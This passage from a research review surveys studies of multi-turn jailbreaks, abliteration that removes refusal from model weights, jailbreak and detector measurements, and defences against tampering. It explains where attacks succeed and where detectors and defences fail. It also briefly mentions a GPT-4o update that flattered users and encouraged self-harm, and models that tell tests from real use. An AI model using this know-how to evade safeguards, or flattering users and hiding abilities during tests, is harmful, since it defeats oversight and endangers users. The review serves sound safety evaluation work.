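| Model | Llama Guard, 1 attempt | Llama Guard, 10 attempts | GPT-4o-mini, 1 attempt | GPT-4o-mini, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 83.3% | 96.8% | 26.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 95.4% | 48.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 93.8% | 63.0% | 95.7% |
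| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 89.0% | 69.6% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 93.2% |

For the DeepSeek model, the one-attempt rate differs by 57 percentage points depending on the judge. In a sample that people also labelled, the GPT judge's labels matched theirs on only 13.4% of this model's replies. Every mismatch was a reply that people labelled harmful and the GPT judge did not, so people labelled at least 86.6% of these replies harmful. Llama Guard's higher rate is therefore probably closer to the truth for this model. For Gemini, however, the GPT judge's labels matched people's more often than Llama Guard's did.

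The researchers kept conversations because they had already succeeded, and the same two judges had helped select them, so these rates don't show how often a typical multi-turn attack works. With two newer judges, the one-attempt rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 68.0% under one and 59.3% under the other.

*MultiBreak* also reports that attack conversations succeed more often as the number of messages rises, and more often than single prompts with the same aims. But a different system wrote the single prompts, and the conversations had already been selected for success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

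### The same attacks under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, with a large and a small budget. With the large budget, each attack used the settings from its original paper and could send the model up to 50 messages. With the small budget, each attack could send at most ten messages and couldn't start again after a failure. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if all three judges agreed.

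These are the success rates against GPT-5, a model from 2025:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| B | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| C | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| D | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| E | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under its original conditions, attack A looks more than three times as effective as attack E. Under equal conditions, E does better than A, and B drops from second place to last. B hardly needed the large budget and fell mostly because its own judge had been very lenient. D lost more from the smaller budget than from the stricter judging.

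The figures in the last column may be too low, since one judge missing a harmful answer is enough to keep it from counting as a success. They also cover the whole GPT-5 service, including any filters around the model, so they don't measure the model's refusals alone.

### Why budgets must match

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

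$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is 0.40 for 10 attempts, 0.64 for 20 and 0.92 for 50. A researcher who gave one attack 10 attempts and another 50 could report that the second was more than twice as effective, even if both used the same method.

Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, because some requests are much easier than others. In *MultiBreak*, the GPT judge rated 26.6% of single attempts against the DeepSeek model as successful. If attempts were independent, 95% of conversations would succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only 77.9% did. Repetition helped less because some conversations succeed almost every time and others almost never. Researchers therefore can't reliably correct for unequal numbers of attempts afterwards and need to give each attack the same number.

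A multi-turn attack gets several attempts, because each message gives the model another chance to produce something harmful, and many attacks also retry a message or restart the conversation after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that success rose as they repeated whole attacks. Random variation on one fixed plan eventually did about as well as a list of different plans, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying repeatedly.

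### How much of the conversation does an attack need?

If earlier messages weaken refusal by preparing the ground, removing them should make the later ones fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on attacks that had already succeeded. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that achieves about the same result:

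$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\, k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. If an attack has four messages and the last two are enough, the horizon is 2 and its ratio to the full length is 0.5.

Two-message attacks had an average ratio of 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. The ratio for a two-message attack is 0.5 if the final message is enough by itself and 1 if both messages are needed, so the final message was enough in about 54% of cases with the first method and 64% with the second. For longer attacks, the average was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. In the largest test, 111 successful five-message attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, so two or three messages were typically enough.

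This suggests that part of the multi-turn advantage comes from searching for messages that work, since about half the conversation could be removed once the search was over. But the attacker couldn't necessarily have skipped the early messages, because the model's replies to them may have helped the attacker write the later ones, as Wei and colleagues point out. The remaining half of the conversation also matters, because many attacks still needed more than their final message.

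Each shortened conversation used to measure the horizon is a new attempt with new replies, so chance can make the horizon look shorter or longer than it is. The researchers suggest repeating the runs to get firmer estimates.

A direct test would allow as many single-prompt attempts as a multi-turn attack has messages, and use the same attacker model and judge for both. None of these three studies did this, so they don't show how much of the multi-turn advantage would remain.

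### Nine models after a larger request

Attackers adapt their messages to the model's replies, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an earlier exchange. Jordan studied that effect more directly in August 2026, using nine commercial models and questions with no dangerous content. The study draws on a finding from social psychology that people who have refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly.

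Each of the 60 questions asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger request asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan asked each model every question ten times directly, ten times after the larger request and ten times after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution. As in the over-refusal screen, a reply counted as an answer only if two judges agreed that it was one.

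| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after a harmless question | Answered after the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
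| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

After the larger request, four of Anthropic's models answered more often, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered less often. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered at similar rates when asked directly, so their starting rates don't explain why they changed in opposite directions.

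The harmless question lowered the answer rate for all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, which rarely answered anyway, the drop could be chance. The choice of baseline also matters. The larger request made three models less willing to answer than a direct question did, but it would seem to make all nine more willing if compared with conversations that began with the harmless question.

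Opus 5 answered the smaller question in 65.8% of conversations overall, but it had clearly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of them. After a clear refusal, it answered the smaller question 42.3% of the time. In the other conversations, where it had often already given part or all of the ranking, it answered at least 97% of the time.

Comparing the 42.3% with the 29.3% for direct questions would be wrong, because clear refusals were probably more common on the questions Opus 5 is least likely to answer. When Jordan compared results for the same questions, the increase after a clear refusal was 27 or 34 percentage points, depending on how the questions were weighted. So the effect doesn't depend on partial answers, though they inflate the headline rate.

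Jordan reran the experiment with larger requests about unrelated institutions to find out whether any refusal would have the same effect. Opus 5 answered 44.0% of the questions after an unrelated request, compared with 27.2% when asked directly in that run and 65.5% after the related request. Haiku 4.5 answered 30.8% directly, 12.7% after the related request and only 0.3% after the unrelated one. All nine models answered more often after the related request than after the unrelated one, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance. The effect of having just declined something varied more between models.

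Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with its previous reply. In most direct refusals in this test, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't know the answer. A model that declines to give an objective ranking for that reason can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it has declined to write something because the text would be harmful, the same objection applies to a shorter version. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't confirm the mechanism.

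The effect did not carry over to requests from public test sets that models had sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and no model became significantly more willing to answer them after a larger request. Opus 5's answer rate fell by 13.3 points, although with only 30 prompts this could be chance. The harmless opening question made little difference here, so its effect in the main experiment isn't a general effect of earlier conversation. None of the follow-up tests used prompts from the harmful test sets, and there is no sign that the technique works as a jailbreak.

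### Detectors that read the conversation

A provider can look for attacks with a separate detector that reads more than the latest message. This is hard to do without flagging too many ordinary conversations.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, and applied it to the user's messages in 537 attack conversations written by people. GradSafe calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to agree to a request, and compares this with the typical change for known harmful requests.

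The first test compared the attacks with 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model. Reading three messages at a time, the detector had a 0.98 probability of ranking a random attack above a random harmless conversation. When the generated conversations were replaced with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, that probability fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts, so a few of these flags were probably correct, but a service couldn't use a detector that flags nine in ten conversations.

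Giving the detector more context didn't reliably help. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.81 when it read each message separately and 0.74 when it read all of the user's messages together. The gap was wider for conversations with at least seven user messages, where the scores were 0.86 and 0.74. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector scored higher with the whole history (0.59) than with separate messages (0.56), so dilution can't be a general rule, though both scores are close to chance.

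The detector did even worse against Crescendo, an automated attack based on gradual escalation. For 149 successful attacks, it scored 0.50 on separate messages and 0.31 on groups of three, so these attacks usually looked more harmless than ordinary conversations. The harmful content tends to appear in the model's replies, and this detector reads only the user's messages.

Using one fixed threshold can also distort comparisons between detectors. Wei and colleagues trained several versions of TurnGate, which decides at each turn whether to block a conversation, and varied how much later results influenced the training of earlier decisions. The versions performed differently at a fixed threshold, but almost equally well when each had a threshold chosen for it individually.

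Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, report much better results with a detector trained on conversations. It reads both sides, turns each message into a vector, and then models how the messages relate to one another. The researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
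|---|---|---|
| New detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| New detector's encoder, with message vectors only averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading up to four recent messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Simply averaging the message vectors made the detector worse on both measures, which suggests that the relations between messages contain useful evidence.

However, the comparison with Claude gives the new detector an advantage. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, assembled both the training and the test conversations. They removed overlapping examples, but some of the same sources and attack types appear in both sets, and the detector had trained on almost 100,000 conversations. The detector also shortens long messages and reads only the last 24 messages, so it can miss evidence from earlier in a long conversation. The longest test conversation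 had 102 messages.

Even with a false-positive rate of 2.8%, the detector would mostly flag harmless conversations if attacks were rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were attacks, it would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless conversations. The false-positive rate could be lower in real use, since the test included harmless conversations designed to resemble attacks. It could also be much higher, as it was for GradSafe, so a provider would need to measure it on its own traffic before blocking anyone.

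## What else changes when refusal is removed?

Removing refusal can also change unrelated behaviour, and the usual tests of ability are poorly suited to detecting this. The evidence for these side effects is recent and limited. The evidence is stronger that a model doesn't gain new abilities when it stops refusing, so the danger depends largely on what it could already do.

### What standard tests can miss

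Most of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited in 2024 scored about as well as before on tests of general ability. This is the main evidence for the popular claim that abliteration removes only refusal.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) describes three typical tests. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects, GSM8K tests multi-step school maths, and HellaSwag tests whether a model understands how everyday events usually unfold. GSM8K is particularly sensitive to damage because a small error in an early step can spoil the final answer. Stable scores on all three are good evidence that an edit hasn't broken a model's knowledge or arithmetic.

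However, these tests only count correct answers. Two models with the same score can differ in how cautious they are, or in what they choose when nobody knows the right answer. The questions are also harmless, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model answers requests it used to refuse. In *Risk and Refusal*, for example, once researchers had suppressed refusal in two models, the models gave many more faulty replies to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

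Limiting the size of an edit doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its abilities either. Young found that capping how much an edit changed the first token of replies did not limit the loss of ability.

### Decisions that no model refused

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for a change in judgement rather than ability. It compared the original versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated copies, and gave all four models the same instructions and background material. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It made five predictions per company each week for 18 weeks, a total of 5,400.

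The two original models made 10,800 decisions between them and never refused. Refusals would have distorted the comparison with the edited models. Suppose a model would predict a rise for 60 of 100 shares, but refuses to answer about 20 troubled companies whose shares it would otherwise predict to fall. It then predicts a rise in 60 of its 80 answers, or 75%. An edit that removed only the refusals would lower this to 60 of 100, or 60%, and the model would appear less optimistic even though none of its forecasts had changed. When the original model answers everything, both versions are compared on the same cases, so any difference between them must be a side effect of the edit.

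The table shows how the abliterated copies differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that were optimistic | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in optimism is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The original and edited models received the same evidence, so the market's rise over the period can't explain the difference. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. None of the models showed any forecasting skill, so the extra optimism didn't reflect better forecasts.

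General damage is an unlikely explanation too. Every reply had the required format, and the two Qwen models did equally well on instruction-following checks. The edited Gemma was slightly worse at naming a specific event that would change its answer.

Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its decisions made with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła argues that the opposite shifts in confidence count against the idea that uncensored models simply speak more freely, which would predict higher confidence in both models. That is reasonable, but erasing the refusal direction also changes the vectors for ordinary requests. If the removed part normally makes a model a little more cautious, the edit could reduce caution even where the model would never have refused. Fafuła proposes comparing the refusal direction with a direction for optimism in each model,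 which would help to test this possibility.

The paper is a draft by one independent researcher, and its results need repeating. The same third party made both edited models and hasn't fully published its procedure, so the models may differ from the originals in other ways. The study didn't test a random edit of similar size, which might also have shifted the models' predictions. It used one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. Of the three hypotheses Fafuła registered in advance, only the one about optimism was confirmed as planned, so the other results are more tentative.

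Fafuła also had to discard a first run of the edited Gemma, because the model's files included an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions. Anyone who studies edited models downloaded from the internet could mistake the effects of a packaging error like this for effects of removing refusal.

### More compliance, hardly more competence

An edited model may agree to a task and still do it badly. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) measured both agreement and performance in three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It used 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 harmful requests outside that scope. It scored the security tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

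| Condition | Security tasks refused | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction erased | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random direction erased | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Erasing the refusal direction made the models comply with harmful requests much more often, but barely improved their performance on security work. Erasing a random direction gave almost the same security score without the rise in unsafe compliance, so that rise seems specific to the refusal direction.

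The small gain in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original models refused only 17% of the security tasks and the edit reduced this to 11%. If a refusal scores zero, perfect answers to all the newly attempted tasks would have added only about 0.06. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks the models attempted but got wrong, and removing refusal was unlikely to fix those.

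Unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 replies to 14, which is a large increase but an imprecise estimate, because the test used 10 harmful requests on three models. A reply counted as unsafe if it wasn't a refusal and contained language typical of instructions, so the instructions wouldn't necessarily have worked. In a pilot with fewer prompts, erasing the direction lowered the security scores of all three models by between 0.08 and 0.12, so it is unclear whether the edit helps with security work.

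Fine-tuning on security tasks improved the score far more than removing refusal did. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to give the kind of answer the scoring rules reward. On four repair tasks where David and Gervais could run the resulting code, the pass rate rose only from 0.25 to 0.50.

### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse even though they don't change its weights. This effect is hard to measure with harmful requests, because few people can judge whether dangerous instructions are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions with known answers. They then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer and checked whether the answers were right.

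They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. One attack, which uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, had a tax of 91%. The tax is measured relative to the model's normal accuracy, so about 8% of the answers obtained with this attack were correct. The highest tax in the study was 92%.

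Other methods barely reduced accuracy, including fine-tuning the model to answer again. The models had therefore kept their ability to do maths, and the attacks that lowered accuracy interfered with its use. Attacks that got answers more often did not reliably get more accurate ones. In a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Jailbreaks then reduced its accuracy by up to 26%, compared with problems reworded to mention harmless things like unicorns.

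These models are now old, and stronger ones seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the attack that was most effective against Anthropic's classifiers.

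Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. In the newer study, by Zhu and colleagues, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question with a code, and weaker models often fail because they can't decode it. The study also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack, as a determined attacker might.

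Strong models may still lose more on complicated work. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary trial, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on a longer agentic task. Zhu and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That seems right, especially for open-weight models, whose users can avoid the loss by changing the weights instead of the prompt.

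### What removal means for misuse

Whether someone gets a useful harmful answer depends on two things, the model's willingness to answer and its ability to do so correctly:

$$P(\text{useful answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

Removing refusal raises the first factor. It can't raise the second by much unless the edit also teaches the model something.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing software. They asked the models to add a well-known security flaw to safe code. The resulting code could be used to train programs that detect such flaws. Some results are ranges because the safe code came from two collections.

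| Model size | Requests refused before abliteration | Flaw introduced successfully after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the collection | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

Abliteration reduced refusal to zero or nearly zero in all three models. The largest model's probability of giving a useful answer rose from zero to about 90% without any training on the task, so it must already have had the ability. The smallest model had hardly ever refused before the edit, and it still failed more than half the time afterwards. Counting only refusals would have made the smallest model look the most dangerous before the edit and all three look equally dangerous after it.

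This is a preliminary study of one flaw in one programming language. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did about equally well, which suggests that the task was too easy to show a difference between them. More than 93% of the edited models' code was still valid, but Carleo and colleagues kept only edited models that passed a check for damage, so the edit may usually do more damage than this result suggests.

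Removing a model's refusals adds little danger of biological weapons if the model contains little information about making them. But if it contains enough to help an expert, its refusals may be the main obstacle to misuse by anyone who runs it on their own computer. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to know what a model can do once it no longer refuses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

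OpenAI tried to find this out before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It removed the models' refusals and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The extra training makes the test more demanding, since an attacker could also teach a model new skills, as David and Gervais did for legitimate security work.

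The resulting models still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models of the time. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

The main objection is that such a test sets only a lower bound on what a modified model can do, because someone with better data or training methods than OpenAI used might reach a higher level of skill. The way researchers run a model can also lead them to underestimate it. In the jailbreak study by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored well below its published results until they let it reason at maximum effort. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

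OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its estimate was probably a demanding one for 2025. The estimate becomes less reliable over time because anyone with the weights can retrain them using data and methods that didn't exist when OpenAI ran the test.

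## Can refusal survive changes to the weights?

So far, refusal survives only some changes to the weights. Several defences help small open-weight models keep refusing after abliteration if the edit resembles the one the defence was designed for. Deliberate fine-tuning is much harder to resist. In a test of 21 models, including some trained specifically to resist tampering, every model gave harmful answers after tampering and kept most of its abilities.

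### Why the protection has to be inside the model

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because every existing copy would have kept working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to show that an open release is irreversible. The paper also argues that filters and other safeguards outside the model are reliable only for hosted systems, because anyone running open weights can switch them off.

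A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model has more ways to defend it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during later fine-tuning or after it. Defences during or after fine-tuning, such as limits on changes to the first few tokens of a reply, work only if the provider controls the fine-tuning. An open-weight model therefore has only the defences its developer added before release.

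According to Casper and colleagues, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make tampering burdensome.

### Spreading the refusal signal

Most refusals are short and similar. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspect that this concentrates the refusal signal and makes it easy to remove. They therefore trained models on extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain the ethical reason. If asked to forge a doctor's note, such a model would first explain what these notes are for.

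They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary replies. They then abliterated the original and fine-tuned models, recalculating the refusal direction for each one. The table shows each model's refusal rate on harmful questions and its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, before and after abliteration.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, retrained | MMLU, original | MMLU, retrained |
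|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 points and the retrained models' by at most 9. The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by about a point. Abliteration then damaged the retrained models' abilities more than the original models' in most respects. Two of the retrained models lost about 5 points on MMLU, and none stayed fully coherent, although all the original models did. The smallest retrained model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

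A developer might welcome this damage, because it leaves whoever removes the refusals with a worse model. But the damage also makes the refusal rates harder to interpret. The judge sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so it could have counted garbled replies, or neutral overviews that never declined the request, as refusals. Some of the replies behind the 91% to 97% rates may therefore not be refusals in the usual sense.

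It is also uncertain whether the signal became more spread out. In the smallest model, abliteration shrank the distance between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% before the retraining and by 13% after it. So the retrained model lost less of the difference between the two groups, but that doesn't show that refusal uses more directions. The original models also had no additional refusal training. A comparison with models trained on short refusals to the same prompts would show whether the length and structure of the refusals matter.

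### Training the model to refuse without the direction

Another group of defences prepares the model for the loss of its refusal direction. During fine-tuning, the developer erases the direction from the model's internal vectors while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to produce refusals in some other way.

In the original results, one such method, ReFAT, reduced the success rate of refusal ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, according to Young. A related method, which randomly erases the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals, cut attack success by about 95%.

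These figures don't show that the new refusals have a broader basis than the old ones. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer but left it just as compact. If training under ablation has the same effect, it protects better against the edit used in training than against other edits. How well it protects against other edits depends partly on how many independent directions can control refusal, which is still disputed.

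### Hiding the signal

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to make the refusal direction hard to find. The method edits the weights once, without further training. Wherever a layer would add the refusal signal to the residual stream, the edited layer adds a small random vector, called an alias. In the simplest version, with refusal direction $\hat{r}$ and alias $a$, a layer's output $y$ becomes

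$$y' = y + (a - \hat{r})(\hat{r}^{\top} y)$$

In the earlier example, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $y = (5, 5)$, so the component of $y$ along $\hat{r}$ is 7. With an alias of $(0.02, -0.01)$, the output becomes $(5, 5) - 7(0.6, 0.8) + 7(0.02, -0.01) = (0.94, -0.67)$. Someone comparing averages would find hardly any of the refusal signal left.

This step affects the signal in almost the same way as abliteration, so by itself it would stop the model refusing. Truong therefore also adjusts the later parts of the network that read the residual stream, so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the signal.

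Truong measures refusal with a score that can fall below zero, so the results aren't percentages:

| | Llama-3-8B, unprotected | Llama-3-8B, with aliases | Gemma-2-9B, unprotected | Gemma-2-9B, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before abliteration | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after abliteration | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
| GSM8K maths problems solved | 70.2% | 68.8% | 56.2% | 33.6% |

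After abliteration, the protected Llama scored 2.16 points higher than the unprotected one, and the protected Gemma 14.70 points higher. Gemma was not necessarily better protected, because its score was still negative and Truong acknowledges that abliteration partly succeeded. The protection also lowered Gemma's GSM8K accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Llama. Truong attributes the larger loss to the larger changes that the method made to Gemma's weights.

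Truong used abliteration both to choose the method's settings and to test the result, so the gains may be smaller against an edit not used in the design. The defence can also only help models that have not yet been released, because once the unprotected weights are public, people can edit those instead.

Young describes a defence that plants decoy directions to mislead the calculation behind abliteration. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 88.7% to 18%. Another defence leaves refusals removable but trains the model to answer most hazardous requests falsely once they are gone. This defence would look like a complete failure if judged by refusal rate, so a fair test has to check whether the answers are correct.

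### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate

Abliteration depends on a difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model to reduce that difference. If $p$ is a request's component along the refusal direction, they measure how well it separates the two groups as

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}(p) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

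In the earlier example, the two averages had components of 7 and 2. If the variance within each group is 1, then $d = 25/2 = 12.5$. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 4, $d$ falls to 0.125 and the groups overlap almost completely. Without dividing by the variances, training could lower $d$ by shrinking all the model's vectors.

Reducing $d$ alone could destroy the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training therefore also penalises the model for departing from its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Another penalty teaches it to refuse even after its reply has begun agreeably, which many models fail to do because their alignment is shallow. At each step, the method trains on the prompts that are still easiest to separate. If the training succeeds, refusal must depend on something that erasing the direction doesn't remove.

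This can be reconciled with the explanation from Abu Shairah and colleagues, who attribute the effect of extended refusals to the distance that remains between the two groups. INSEP reduces the separation only along the refusal direction, and the groups may stay far apart along other directions.

### Seven defences under the same attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They applied four kinds of abliteration, along with an attack that forces the opening of the reply. A low rate of harmful answers can also come from a broken model, so they combined safety and quality in one score:

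$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

The score includes directness, the share of replies that address the question asked, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B show why. Refusal aliases reduced average harm to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below INSEP's 0.08. But only 53% of the replies from the model with aliases were direct, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 85% of the original. Its score was therefore about $0.94 \times 0.53 \times 0.85 \approx 0.42$, lower than both the 0.47 for the model with no defence and the 0.86 for INSEP.

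The next table gives the average over all the models tested.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Makes harmful and harmless requests hard to separate | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful replies | 0.56 |
| ART | Trains the model to refuse under ablation | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains the model under hostile changes to its internal state | 0.52 |
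| Booster | Limits the effect of harmful fine-tuning | 0.47 |
| No defence | | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | Trains the model to refuse under ablation | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases | Hide the refusal signal | 0.38 |

Each of the six rival defences did worse than no defence on at least one model, and ReFAT did so on five of the eight. The figure for refusal aliases covers only seven models, but they would still rank below having no defence on those seven alone.

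INSEP leads by a large margin, but on a test its own designers created. They compared several collections of training prompts to choose INSEP's, but ran the rival defences with their published settings. When they searched for better settings for one rival, circuit breakers, its score on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.46 to 0.76, which closed most of the gap to INSEP. They also tested ART alone, although its developers had proposed it as an addition to another defence. INSEP's advantage is less clear on Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.63 and ART scored 0.61.

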